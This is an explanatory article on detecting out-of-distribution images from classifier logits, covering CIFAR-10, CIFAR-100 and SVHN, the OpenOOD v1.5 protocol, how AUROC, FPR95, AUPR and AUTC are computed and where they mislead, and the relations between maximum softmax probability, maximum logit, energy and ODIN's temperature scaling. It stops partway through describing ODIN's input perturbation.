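# Out-of-distribution detection from classifier logits, measured by AUROC on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN

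## Classifier outputs, the datasets and the detection task

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection means flagging inputs that belong to none of the classes in a classifier's training data. An image classifier outputs one number for each class on a fixed list, even when the image shows nothing on that list. Researchers look for a score, computed from these numbers or from the network's inner layers, that tends to be higher for images of the listed classes than for other images. Much of this work uses three public datasets of small colour images: CIFAR-10 (animals and vehicles), CIFAR-100 (a hundred finer classes) and SVHN (digits from house numbers).

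A network trained on CIFAR-10 has ten outputs, one for each class (airplane, automobile, bird, cat, deer, dog, frog, horse, ship and truck), and no output for "none of these". Given a cropped photo of a house number, such as a white 7 on a brick wall, it still returns ten numbers, and a program that picks the largest will report a class such as ship or truck.

A classifier can assign a high probability to a wrong answer. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and found that the top class received a probability of 91% on average. Their CIFAR-10 network gave its top class an average of 72% on photographs of scenes. The probability alone is therefore a poor guide to whether an image belongs to one of the training classes. But these probabilities were usually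 lower than those for images from the training classes, and detection relies on that difference.

Shafaei, Schmidt and Little (2018), in *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors*, doubt that adding a "none" class for out-of-distribution inputs can work for natural images, because no finite sample covers everything the class would have to include. They state this as an assumption and do not test it.

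### Features, logits and the loss

A classification network has two parts. In the notation of Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier (2025), in *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts*, an encoder first turns the image x into a vector h, the penultimate features. A last linear layer then turns h into one raw number per class, the logit:

z_k = w_k · h + b_k

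Here w_k is the weight vector of class k and b_k a constant, the bias. The logits can take any value, positive or negative. The softmax function converts them into probabilities that sum to one:

p_k = exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

With three classes and logits of 4, 1 and 0, the softmax probabilities are 0.936, 0.047 and 0.017. Softmax exponentiates the logits, so a lead of three units makes the first class about twenty times as probable as the second.

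Training adjusts all the weights to reduce the cross-entropy, which for an image with the correct label y is the negative logarithm of the probability of y:

loss = −log p_y = log Σ_j exp(z_j) − z_y = log(1 + Σ_{j≠y} exp(z_j − z_y))

The last form depends only on the differences between logits. Adding 10 to every logit in the example gives 14, 11 and 10, which raises the largest logit from 4 to 14 but leaves the probabilities and the loss (0.066 if the first class is correct) unchanged. Cross-entropy therefore does not fix the shared level of the logits, and anyone who argues that the size of the largest logit is a sign of familiarity has to explain what else fixes that level.

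Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the softmax probabilities unchanged, but multiplying the logits changes them. Logits of 8, 2 and 0 give the first class a probability of 0.997 and cut the loss to 0.003, so a network that already classifies an image correctly can lower its loss further just by stretching the differences between logits. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) blurs the two cases when it describes softmax as discarding absolute magnitudes. It illustrates this with two three-class logit vectors of very different size that both give a top probability of 0.70. The other probabilities nearly match as well, and by the formula above two such vectors can differ by little more than a shared offset.

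### What a detector decides

A detector compares a score S(x) for an image x with a threshold τ. *Logit Mixture Outlier Exposure for Fine-grained Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2025) gives the usual rule, which labels x in-distribution (ID) if S(x) is at least τ and OOD otherwise. Suppose the score is the largest logit, an SVHN house number scores 5, and nineteen out of twenty CIFAR-10 test images score 7 or more. A threshold of 7 then rejects the house number but also wrongly rejects one in twenty CIFAR-10 images.

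*OpenOOD v1.5* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a public benchmark for comparing detectors, reverses the sign in this rule, so a higher score means more OOD. The two forms are equivalent. Whoever deploys the detector must choose τ, but most papers evaluate only the score, using AUROC, which is the probability that a random ID image scores higher than a random OOD image.

An image is in-distribution if its true label is one of the classes the network was trained to recognize. Zhang and colleagues point out that a blurred photograph of a dog is therefore still in-distribution for a CIFAR-10 network, because "dog" is one of the CIFAR-10 classes. A dog that the network mistakes for a cat is also in-distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel treated detecting such mistakes as a separate task from out-of-distribution detection, although they used the same score for both.

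### CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and SVHN

Alex Krizhevsky, Vinod Nair and Geoffrey Hinton made both CIFAR datasets by labelling parts of a larger collection, 80 Million Tiny Images. CIFAR-10 has 6,000 images per class, while CIFAR-100 has 600, of which 500 are for training. The 100 classes in CIFAR-100 are grouped into 20 superclasses, such as "large carnivores" and "household furniture", and each image has a fine label for its class and a coarse label for its superclass.

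To build SVHN (Street View House Numbers), Netzer, Wang and colleagues ran a detector over Google Street View images from several countries and paid workers to locate and transcribe the digits, as described in *Reading Digits in Natural Images with Unsupervised Feature Learning*. OOD experiments use the cropped version, in which each image is centred on one digit and is the same size as a CIFAR image. The digits vary widely in font, colour and lighting, and many are blurred. The paper reports human accuracy of 98% on the test set.

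| Dataset | Content | Classes | Image size | Training images | Test images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | animals and vehicles | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| CIFAR-100 | animals, plants, people, objects, scenes | 100 | 32 × 32, colour | 50,000 | 10,000 |
| SVHN | house-number digits | 10 | 32 × 32, colour | 73,257 | 26,032 |

SVHN also has 531,131 extra training digits, which its makers describe as somewhat easier. The three datasets are appealing largely because they share an image format. A network trained on one accepts images from the others without resizing, so a detector cannot exploit traces of resizing. Zhang and colleagues excluded two older OOD sets from their benchmark because visible artefacts in the images made detection trivial.

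### Near-OOD and far-OOD

For a CIFAR-10 network, CIFAR-100 counts as near-OOD and SVHN as far-OOD. Zhang and colleagues base this grouping on image content. CIFAR-100 images show particular objects, as CIFAR-10 images do. Both sets come from Tiny Images, so they differ mainly in object class and little in style, resolution or colour statistics. SVHN images show house numbers and differ from CIFAR-10 in both subject and low-level image statistics, which gives a detector more differences to use. In *OpenOOD*, the first version of the benchmark, Yang, Wang and colleagues describe near-OOD sets as having a semantic shift (new classes) and far-OOD sets as also having an obvious covariate shift (a new kind of image).

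The full near-OOD group for CIFAR-10 consists of CIFAR-100 and Tiny ImageNet, a set of small object photographs. The far-OOD group consists of SVHN, the handwritten digits of MNIST, Textures and the scene photographs of Places365. For a network trained on CIFAR-100, CIFAR-10 replaces CIFAR-100 in the near-OOD group, and the other datasets stay the same. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) still uses these groups. The first OpenOOD paper lists FashionMNIST, a set of clothing images, instead of the SVHN used in version 1.5, so the two papers' far-OOD averages are not directly comparable.

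Measurements of image similarity support the ordering, though not the exact labels. *Raising the Bar on the Evaluation of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2022) used FID, a distance between the feature statistics of two image sets, to compare several sets with the CIFAR-10 training images. CIFAR-100 was slightly farther from the training images than the paper's own synthetic near-OOD images were, and SVHN was much farther. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier instead measured distances with CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions, and clustered the OOD sets into three groups. SVHN was in the middle group for the CIFAR networks and in the far group only for a network trained on Tiny ImageNet.

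OOD tests can be harder than CIFAR-100. *Can We Ignore Labels In Out of Distribution Detection?* (2025) proposes "adjacent" OOD tests with much more overlap in features, such as the same face with a different expression. Still, *Exploring the Limits of Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) reports that some vans and trucks look alike across CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, so the two sets are close in places.

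Near-OOD images are also not always harder to detect than far-OOD images. The labels describe the images, so difficulty has to be measured for a given network and score. Using the largest softmax probability as the score, Zhang and colleagues measured an average AUROC of 88.03% on the near-OOD group and 90.73% on the far-OOD group for CIFAR-10, so the near group was harder, as expected. For CIFAR-100, the far group was harder, with an average AUROC of 77.76% compared with 80.27% for the near group.

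### The OpenOOD v1.5 protocol

AUROC depends on the network as well as on the score, so a comparison between scores needs a fixed way of training. For both CIFAR sets, Zhang and colleagues train a ResNet-18, a convolutional network of 18 layers with shortcut connections, for 100 epochs (passes through the training images). The rest of the recipe is as follows:

- Loss: cross-entropy, for all scores that take the trained network as it is.
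- Optimiser: stochastic gradient descent with momentum 0.9, in batches of 128 images.
- Learning rate: 0.1 at the start, falling along a cosine curve.
- Weight decay: 0.0005, a pull on every weight towards zero in proportion to its size.

The resulting networks classify 95.06% of CIFAR-10 test images and 77.25% of CIFAR-100 test images correctly. Methods that change the training may deviate from the recipe wherever their original code does.

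Weight decay affects the average of an image's logits, which cross-entropy does not constrain. The derivative of the loss with respect to each logit is p_k, or p_k − 1 for the correct class, and these derivatives sum to zero over the classes. Gradient steps on the loss therefore leave the sum of the weight vectors w_k unchanged, while weight decay shrinks it at every step. By a rough calculation, this recipe shrinks the sum more than ten-thousandfold. If the decay also applies to the biases, as it commonly does, the average logit of an image ends up close to zero, and the largest logit then measures how far the top class's logit is above the average. Without weight decay, the average logit would partly depend on the random initial weights.

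Zhang and colleagues train each network three times from scratch and report the mean and standard deviation, whereas the first OpenOOD used a single run. The far-OOD average for CIFAR-10 is 91.10% (standard deviation 0.89 points) when the score is the largest logit, and 90.73% (standard deviation 0.43 points) when it is the largest softmax probability. With this much variation, three runs cannot establish a difference of 0.37 points.

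The data splits separate the images used to choose detector settings from those used in the final test. The classifiers train on all 50,000 training images. The 10,000 ID test images are split into 1,000 for validation and 9,000 for testing. The OOD validation set consists of 1,000 Tiny ImageNet images from 20 classes that do not occur in the OOD test sets. The benchmark removes 1,203 Tiny ImageNet images and 1,305 Places365 images whose content overlaps with the CIFAR classes. When a detector has adjustable settings, the software tries them on the validation images and uses the setting with the best AUROC for the test.

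Several well-known earlier papers chose their settings on the test images, including the OOD ones. Zhang and colleagues name four from 2018 to 2021, among them the papers that introduced ODIN, which rescales the logits and slightly perturbs the input, and the Mahalanobis detector, which measures how far the features lie from each class's average. This practice inflates results for two reasons. First, picking the highest score favors settings that scored well by chance. If twenty settings are equally good and their measured AUROCs vary independently by about one point, the one with the highest score will look almost two points better than it is. Second, a setting can work for one kind of unfamiliar image and fail on another, and a detector in use will receive images that nobody collected in advance.

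*Hyperparameter-Free Out-of-Distribution Detection Using Softmax of Scaled Cosine Similarity* (2019) showed the second effect directly. It tuned ODIN and the Mahalanobis detector on each OOD set in turn and tested them on the others, and the AUROC of both varied with the tuning set. The paper was promoting a rival method that needs no tuning, but Shafaei and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion a year earlier with a wider comparison. They fitted each detector on one outlier set and measured its accuracy on a third dataset not used for fitting. Across 308 such triplets, accuracy was lower than in the usual two-dataset test, which uses the same outliers for fitting and evaluation.

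A separate validation set reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. The OpenOOD validation images have different classes from the test images, but they come from Tiny ImageNet, as does half of the near-OOD group, and they resemble that half far more than they resemble the house numbers in SVHN. *Tuning Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detectors Without Given OOD Data* (2026) addresses the harder case where no OOD images are available, and finds no earlier systematic study of it. One of the substitutes it tests is tuning on adversarially perturbed ID images.

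The largest softmax probability and the largest logit have no settings, so this kind of tuning cannot inflate their results. It can inflate the results of the methods that papers compare them with, and of a training change whose strength someone chose by looking at the AUROC on SVHN.

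## How AUROC is computed and what it leaves out

AUROC is the area under the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots a detector's true positive rate against its false positive rate at every possible threshold. The area summarizes the detector's performance across all thresholds in one number.

### From a moving threshold to an area

Take four ID images with scores of 9, 7, 6 and 4, and four OOD images with scores of 8, 5, 3 and 2. With ID as the positive class, the true positive rate (TPR) is the share of ID images that score at least the threshold τ, and the false positive rate (FPR) is the share of OOD images that do. Above 9, both rates are zero. Lowering the threshold then lets in one image at a time:

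| Threshold | ID images accepted | OOD images accepted | TPR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 8 | 1 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 7 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 6 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 4 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 4 | 3 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 2 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 1 |

The ROC curve plots TPR on the vertical axis against FPR on the horizontal axis. Here it rises by 1/4 for each ID image and moves right by 1/4 for each OOD image. Each move to the right adds a column 1/4 wide to the area under the curve, and the column's height is the share of ID images that score higher than that OOD image. For the OOD scores 8, 5, 3 and 2, the heights are 1/4, 3/4, 1 and 1, so the area is (1 + 3 + 4 + 4)/16 = 0.75.

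This sum also counts pairs. Four ID and four OOD images form 16 pairs, and in 12 of them the ID image has the higher score. For m ID images and n OOD images:

AUROC = (pairs with the ID score higher + ½ × tied pairs) / (m × n)

Ties count half because tied images pass a threshold together, so the ROC curve moves diagonally and only half of the rectangle it crosses lies beneath it. A score unrelated to whether an image is in-distribution gives an AUROC of about 0.5, and perfect separation gives 1. Most papers report AUROC as a percentage.

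Hanley and McNeil (1982) used the equivalence between area and pairwise comparisons to apply an older rank test, the Wilcoxon statistic, to ROC curves. In their example, a reader rated 58 normal and 51 abnormal CT images on a five-point scale, which is coarse enough that ties are common. The abnormal image had the higher rating in 2,487 of the 2,958 normal-abnormal pairs and the same rating in 310. Counting each tie as half gives an area of 0.893.

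### Only the order of the scores matters

AUROC depends on which of two scores is higher, not by how much. Applying the same strictly increasing function to every score therefore leaves AUROC unchanged. For example, doubling the eight scores above, adding 100 to them or taking their exponentials still leaves 12 of 16 pairs in the right order.

A strictly increasing function is guaranteed to preserve a score's AUROC only if the same function is applied to every image. The largest softmax probability depends on all the logits, so it is not a function of the largest logit alone. Logits of 4, 1 and 0 give a top probability of 0.94, while logits of 5, 4.5 and 4 give 0.51. The largest logit and the largest probability therefore rank these two images in opposite orders, and the two scores can have different AUROCs. Subtracting a different constant from the score for each predicted class can also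 reorder images.

Rounding can break the rule. In single-precision arithmetic, the top probability rounds to exactly 1 once the largest logit leads the others by about 17. Two images with leads of 20 and 30 would therefore tie, although their exact probabilities differ.

### Which class is positive

Making OOD the positive class doesn't change AUROC if the sign of the score is also reversed. Hendrycks and Gimpel explain this with the identity P(S > E) = P(−E > −S), where S and E are the scores of a positive and a negative example before the switch. Switching the labels without reversing the sign turns an AUROC of 0.75 into 0.25, which is a common explanation for values far below 0.5.

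FPR95 does change. It is the false positive rate at the threshold where the true positive rate reaches 95%, so its meaning depends on the positive class:

- With ID as positive, it is the share of OOD images the detector accepts when it accepts 95% of ID images.
- With OOD as positive, it is the share of ID images the detector wrongly flags when it catches 95% of OOD images.

With only four images per class, reaching 95% means getting all four right. Accepting every ID image requires lowering the threshold to 4, which also accepts two of the four OOD images, a false positive rate of 50%. With the same eight scores, catching every OOD image requires raising the threshold above 8, which rejects three of the four ID images, or 75%.

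Hendrycks and Gimpel treat ID examples as the positive class in their AUROC experiments, as does *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks* (2017), which introduced ODIN. In OpenOOD v1.5, Zhang and colleagues treat OOD examples as the positive class and cite Hendrycks and Gimpel as a precedent, although Hendrycks and Gimpel report some results both ways.

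Later work mixes the conventions. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical imaging benchmark, treats OOD as the positive class but measures FPR95 at the threshold where the detector classifies 95% of the ID data correctly. The pytorch-ood library labels OOD inputs as positive (*Source code for pytorch_ood.utils.metrics*), while the detectors toolkit labels ID inputs as positive.

*RankOOD* (Denipitiyage, Karunanayake and colleagues, 2025) defines FPR95 with ID as positive. But its average AUROCs and standard deviations for older methods match those of Zhang and colleagues to the last digit, so the FPR95 values beside them probably also come from OpenOOD and were computed with OOD as positive.

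The area under the precision-recall curve, AUPR, also depends on which class is treated as positive. Recall is the same as TPR, and precision is the share of inputs the detector labels positive that are positive. One common way to compute AUPR is to go down the ranking, note the precision each time a positive image appears, and average these values. In the example, this gives 0.77 with ID as positive and 0.83 with OOD as positive.

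AUPR also depends on how many ID and OOD images the test set contains. A score that ranks images at random gets an AUPR roughly equal to the share of positives. OpenOOD tests CIFAR-10 against SVHN with 9,000 ID images, and if it uses all 26,032 SVHN test images, random ranking gets an AUPR of about 26% with ID as positive and 74% with OOD as positive. With 9,000 OOD images instead, it would get about 50% in either case. An AUPR of 80% can therefore be strong or weak, depending on the mix of images and which class is positive. For this reason, Hendrycks and Gimpel print the random baseline next to every AUPR.

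### Sampling error and the spread between training runs

A measured AUROC would come out slightly different with another sample of test images. Hanley and McNeil derived a short formula for the standard error. With A for the AUROC, n₊ for the number of positive images and n₋ for the number of negative images:

SE² = [A(1 − A) + (n₊ − 1)(Q₁ − A²) + (n₋ − 1)(Q₂ − A²)] / (n₊ n₋)

Q₁ ≈ A/(2 − A) and Q₂ ≈ 2A²/(1 + A)

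Q₁ is the probability that two random positive images both outscore one random negative image. Q₂ is the probability that one random positive image outscores two random negative images, or, in the medical terms used by the software company GraphPad, that one random patient outscores two random controls. The formula needs both Q₁ and Q₂ because pairs that share an image are not independent. For example, one SVHN image with an unusually high score can outscore thousands of CIFAR-10 images, ranking all those pairs wrongly.

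With OOD as the positive class, n₊ = 26,032 SVHN images and n₋ = 10,000 CIFAR images. At an AUROC of A = 0.90, Q₁ − A² = 0.0082 and Q₂ − A² = 0.0426, so the numerator is 0.09 + 213.0 + 426.3 = 639.3. Dividing by the 260,320,000 pairs and taking the square root gives a standard error of 0.0016, or 0.16 percentage points. A 95% interval would extend about 0.3 points in each direction. If all the pairs were independent, the standard error would be only 0.002 points. For the 109 CT images, the same formula gives a standard error of more than 3 points.

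Swapping the positive class in the formula raises the estimated sampling error from 0.16 to 0.21 points, although the true error cannot depend on which class is called positive. The estimate changes because the short expressions for Q₁ and Q₂ assume exponentially distributed scores, and the two classes are not interchangeable under that assumption. The result is therefore best treated as a rough estimate.

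Retraining the network usually changes AUROC more than sampling error does. On CIFAR-10 against SVHN, Denipitiyage and colleagues list standard deviations over three runs of 0.40 points for the largest softmax probability and 0.94 points for the largest logit, about two and a half and six times the sampling error, respectively. With CIFAR-100 as the OOD set, the two errors are closer. For the largest softmax probability, the standard deviation between runs is 0.33 points, and the formula gives a sampling error of about 0.26 points for 10,000 images in each set.

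A standard deviation estimated from three runs is imprecise. If the results follow a normal distribution, a 95% interval for the true standard deviation runs from about half the measured value to more than six times it. The ratio of 2.5 or 6 is therefore a rough estimate, but a paper that trains one network and reports only the sampling error leaves out the variation between training runs, which is probably larger.

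When two scores are computed on the same images, the errors in their AUROCs are correlated, because an image that is hard for one score is often hard for the other. These errors partly cancel when one AUROC is subtracted from the other. *A method of comparing the areas under receiver operating characteristic curves* (1983) accounts for this correlation, which reduces the standard error of the difference. If the correlation is 0.9 and each AUROC has a standard error of 0.16 points, the standard error of the difference is about 0.07 points.

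Training runs can be paired in the same way, by subtracting one method's AUROC from the other's for each trained network and checking how much the difference varies across networks. The main OpenOOD results table lists a separate mean and standard deviation for each method, so readers cannot recover the per-network differences from it.

### The threshold and the base rate

AUROC averages over all thresholds, so two scores can have almost the same AUROC and still perform differently at the threshold someone wants to use. In Denipitiyage and colleagues' results for CIFAR-10 against SVHN, the largest logit has a slightly higher AUROC than the largest softmax probability, by at most 0.3 points, but its FPR95 is worse, at 35% compared with 26%. The two ROC curves must therefore cross.

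*OOD-RL-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for reinforcement learning, compares AUROC with FPR95 and with the delay before a detector raises the alarm. For simpler kinds of anomaly, the same few detectors do best on all three. It still recommends deciding whether ranking, false alarms or delay matters most before choosing a detector, and not choosing by AUROC alone.

The other missing quantity is the base rate, the share of inputs that are OOD. Suppose 1 input in 1,000 is OOD and the detector catches 95% of them at a false positive rate of 48%. That is the average FPR95 of the largest softmax probability on the near-OOD group for CIFAR-10, if OOD counts as positive. Out of a million inputs:

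- 1,000 are OOD, and the detector catches 950 of them.
- 999,000 are ID, and the detector wrongly flags 479,520 of them.
- Of the 480,470 alarms, 950 are right, or about 0.2%.

The same score has an AUROC of 88%. Hendrycks and Gimpel call 80–90% "good" in a rough grading that they describe as debatable. The grading may suit comparisons between detectors, but a detector whose alarms are false 499 times out of 500 is unusable.

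The result also depends on the convention for FPR95. If the 48% instead meant that the detector accepts 48% of OOD images when it accepts 95% of ID images, it would raise 520 correct alarms and 49,950 false ones. About 1% of alarms would then be correct, five times the earlier share.

For half the alarms to be right while catching 95% of OOD inputs, the detector could flag only about 0.1% of ID inputs. On an ROC curve with OOD as positive, this range is a strip of width 0.001 at the left edge. It can contribute at most 0.1 points to the AUROC, less than the sampling error calculated above. A test set with 9,000 ID images could hardly measure performance in this range, since 0.1% of them is nine images.

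*A Survey on Assessing the Generalization Envelope of Deep Neural Networks* (2020) and *What Information Matters?* (2026), a paper on graph data, both warn that AUROC can mislead when one class is much rarer than the other. The second recommends AUPR for such cases. TPR and FPR are each computed within one class, so AUROC doesn't change with the base rate. It misleads readers who take a high value to mean that most alarms are right.

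AUPR helps only if the test set has a realistic mix of ID and OOD images. If a detector catches 95% of OOD images and wrongly flags 48% of ID images, 85% of its alarms would be correct on a test set with 9,000 ID and 26,032 OOD images, because most of the images are OOD. If only 1 in 1,000 images were OOD, 0.2% of its alarms would be correct. *Out-of-Distribution Detection on Graphs* (2025) reports AUPR separately for each share of OOD inputs, which is more informative.

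### Criticism and a proposed replacement

*Beyond AUROC & co.* (Humblot-Renaux et al., 2023) argues that the usual metrics give too little weight to the choice of threshold. Suppose one detector spreads its ID scores evenly between 0.51 and 1 and its OOD scores between 0 and 0.50, while another puts all ID scores above 0.95 and all OOD scores below 0.05. Both have an AUROC of 1, but at a threshold of 0.60 the first rejects 18% of ID images and the second rejects none. The second detector is safer in practice because nobody knows the best threshold exactly.

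Their alternative is the area under the threshold curve (AUTC), which requires scores on a scale from 0 to 1. At each threshold, it averages the share of OOD images the detector accepts and the share of ID images it rejects. It then averages the results over all thresholds. Lower values are better. The two detectors just described have AUTCs of about 0.25 and 0.03.

The calculation simplifies. Averaged over thresholds from 0 to 1, the share of OOD images accepted is the mean OOD score, and the share of ID images rejected is 1 minus the mean ID score. Therefore:

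AUTC = ½ × [1 − (mean ID score − mean OOD score)]

AUTC thus measures the gap between two averages, so it depends on the scale of the score. Rescaling the eight scores from the first example to run from 0 to 1 gives an AUTC of 0.36. Taking exponentials before rescaling gives 0.40. Applying a steep S-shaped function centred on 5.5, which pushes scores towards 0 or 1, brings AUTC down to almost 0.25. AUROC stays at 0.75 in all three cases because every threshold on the old scale has a counterpart on the new scale that accepts exactly the same images.

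Raw logits have no fixed range, so AUTC also depends on how they are rescaled. If rescaling maps the lowest test score to 0 and the highest to 1, a single image with a very large logit compresses the other scores into a narrow range and pushes AUTC towards 0.5. The largest softmax probability is less affected because it already lies between 0 and 1. But any difference between its AUTC and that of the largest logit would partly reflect how each score was scaled.

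There is good reason to keep AUROC for comparing scores. *STOOD-X methodology* (2025) defends it because it does not depend on a threshold and is the standard metric on the OpenOOD leaderboard. Not depending on a threshold is useful when nobody has yet decided how to weigh the two kinds of error. Using the leaderboard's metric makes new results comparable with old ones, but it doesn't show that AUROC measures the right thing. In practice, an engineer can set the threshold at a chosen percentile of the scores of held-out ID images, so that the scale of the score doesn't matter.

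AUROC also varies less between training runs than FPR95. Denipitiyage and colleagues list standard deviations over three runs of 0.25 points for AUROC and 3.92 points for FPR95, using the largest softmax probability as the score on the near-OOD group for CIFAR-10. FPR95 depends on a single point on the curve, often among the most difficult images, while AUROC uses every pair of in-distribution and OOD images. With three trained networks, a difference of two or three points in FPR95 may be chance.

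None of these metrics account for unfamiliar objects that an object detector overlooks entirely, because those objects get no score. *FindMeIfYouCan* (2025) examines whether AUROC and FPR95 are sufficient for object detectors in safety-critical use, and it adds metrics that count how many unknown objects the detector finds. This problem does not arise with a CIFAR classifier, which gives every image a score.

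AUTC is sometimes used, and pytorch-ood computes it alongside AUROC. But *What Information Matters?* still evaluates its detectors with AUROC, AUPR and FPR95, and *OpenMIBOOD* keeps AUROC as its primary metric.

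## Maximum softmax probability, maximum logit and energy

The simplest OOD scores reduce an image's logits to a single number, without access to the training data. Three are in common use: the maximum softmax probability (MSP), the maximum logit (z_max) and the energy score. For an image with logits z_1 to z_K, they are:

MSP = max_k exp(z_k) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

z_max = max_k z_k

energy score = log Σ_k exp(z_k)

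A higher value of any of these scores is evidence that the image is in-distribution. Hendrycks and Gimpel proposed maximum softmax probability (MSP) as a baseline in 2016. Using a wide residual network, they measured an AUROC of 95% for distinguishing CIFAR-10 images from photographs of scenes, and 91% for distinguishing CIFAR-100 images from the same photographs. They also tested a score that uses all the class probabilities by measuring their divergence from a uniform distribution. Its AUROCs were close to those of MSP.

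Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019) named the maximum logit MaxLogit in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*. Liu, Owens and colleagues (2020) introduced the energy score in *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection*. They follow the physics convention, in which a familiar input has low energy, so they define energy as the formula above with a minus sign. They use the negative energy as the score.

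### How the three scores are related

The top softmax probability is exp(z_max) divided by Σ_k exp(z_k). Taking logarithms gives:

log MSP = z_max − energy score

To see how far apart the energy score and the maximum logit can be, take the factor exp(z_max) out of the sum:

energy score = z_max + log Σ_k exp(z_k − z_max)

The term for the top class equals 1, and every other term lies between 0 and 1. The sum is therefore between 1 and K, and its logarithm between 0 and log K:

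z_max ≤ energy score ≤ z_max + log K

The value of log K is 2.3 for CIFAR-10 and 4.6 for CIFAR-100. The energy score reaches the upper limit only if all the logits are equal. By the first identity, the gap between the two scores is −log MSP, which is 0.01 when the top class has a probability of 0.99 and 0.69 when it has a probability of 0.5. The two scores are therefore nearly equal on images that the network classifies confidently, and can differ noticeably only when it divides its probability among several classes.

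Two sets of logits for a three-class network show how MSP can disagree with the other two:

| Logits | MSP | Maximum logit | Energy score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 9, 0 | 0.73 | 10 | 10.31 |
| 6, 0, 0 | 0.995 | 6 | 6.005 |

Suppose the first row is an ID image that falls between two similar classes, such as a dog that looks a little like a cat, and the second row is a house number. MSP wrongly gives the house number the higher score, while the maximum logit and the energy score both rank the dog higher.

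The reverse happens when an OOD image raises the logits of several classes at once, while an ID image has modest logits but its top logit is far above the others. For example, an ID image with logits of 5, −2 and −2 has an MSP of 0.998, and an OOD image with logits of 7, 6.5 and 6 has an MSP of 0.51, so MSP ranks the pair correctly. The ID image has a lower maximum logit (5 versus 7) and a lower energy score (5.00 versus 7.68), so both of these scores rank the pair incorrectly.

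*Out-of-Distribution Detection with Adaptive Top-K Logits Integration* (Shijo, Yoshihama and colleagues, 2025) compares the three scores by whether each logit raises or lowers them. All three rise with the largest logit. Increasing any other logit lowers MSP, raises the energy score and leaves the maximum logit unchanged. If the logit of a lower-ranked class j rises by a small amount δ, log MSP falls by about p_j δ and the energy score rises by the same amount, where p_j is the softmax probability of class j. Which score works best therefore depends largely on whether the lower-ranked logits tend to be higher for ID images or for OOD images.

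The identity can also be written as z_max = log MSP + energy score. If MSP and the energy score both rank one image above another, so does the maximum logit. If they rank the two images differently, the maximum logit gives the same ranking as whichever of log MSP and the energy score differs more between the images. Its AUROC usually falls between the other two, but it can fall outside them because the maximum logit may rank most of these disputed pairs correctly or most of them incorrectly.

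### Temperature scaling and ODIN

ODIN, the detector introduced in *Enhancing The Reliability of Out-of-distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, keeps the top softmax probability as its score but changes how it is computed. Its first change is to divide every logit by a temperature T before the softmax:

p_k(T) = exp(z_k / T) / Σ_j exp(z_j / T)

A temperature of 1 gives the ordinary softmax. As T grows, all the probabilities approach 1/K. The top class stays the same at every temperature, but the order of two images can change. To see this, extend the earlier example to ten classes by adding zeros, so that the ID image has logits of 10, 9 and eight zeros, and the OOD image has 6 and nine zeros:

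| Temperature | Top probability, ID image | Top probability, OOD image |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.731 | 0.978 |
| 2 | 0.602 | 0.691 |
| 5 | 0.345 | 0.269 |
| 1,000 | 0.1008 | 0.1005 |

The two images have the same maximum softmax probability at a temperature of about 2.5, and above that the in-distribution image ranks higher. At a temperature of 1,000, both probabilities are close to 1/10, but the small difference is enough because AUROC depends only on ranking.

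A series expansion shows what the score measures at high temperatures. Write Δ_k for the gap z_max − z_k. The top probability is 1 / Σ_k exp(−Δ_k / T). When T is much larger than the gaps, each exponential is approximately 1 − Δ_k/T + Δ_k²/(2T²), which gives:

p_max(T) ≈ 1 / (K − (1/T) Σ_k Δ_k + (1/(2T²)) Σ_k Δ_k²)

The last term shrinks with the square of T, so at a high enough temperature the sum of the gaps decides the ranking. Dividing this sum by K − 1 gives the quantity that the paper calls U1:

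U1 = (1/(K − 1)) Σ_k (z_max − z_k) = (K/(K − 1)) × (z_max − mean logit)

Because the factor K/(K − 1) is the same for every image, the softmax at a large temperature ranks images by the maximum logit minus the mean logit. As T approaches zero, the smallest gap dominates, and the ranking follows the difference between the two largest logits. The ordinary softmax, with T = 1, lies between these two rankings.

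In the ten-class example, U1 is 9 for the ID image and 6 for the OOD image. With three classes, the values are 5.5 and 6, so a high temperature would not have corrected the ranking. One class with a logit close to the maximum affects the average much more in a three-class network, where it is one of two other classes, than in a ten-class network, where it is one of nine.

The paper's explanation for why a high temperature helps uses a second quantity, U2, the average of the squared gaps. It equals U1² plus the variance of the gaps. Among images with the same U1, ID images tended to have a higher U2 because their lower-ranked logits were more spread out. For a CIFAR-10 dog, the logit for cat was close to the top, while those for the vehicle classes were far below it. For a cropped Tiny ImageNet photograph, one logit was large and the others were close together. A higher U2 lowers the top probability,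 so at ordinary temperatures ID images get lower scores because some of their classes are similar. At a high temperature, this effect is negligible.

Because U1 subtracts the mean logit, adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change it. This is also true of MSP, but not of the maximum logit. If the mean logit is the same for every image, U1 and the maximum logit rank the images identically. Networks trained with the OpenOOD recipe probably come close to meeting this condition, since weight decay pulls the mean logit towards zero. For such a network, temperature scaling alone should give nearly the same AUROC as the maximum logit.

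ODIN's second change is a small perturbation of the input:

x′ = x + ε · sign(∇_x log p_max(T))

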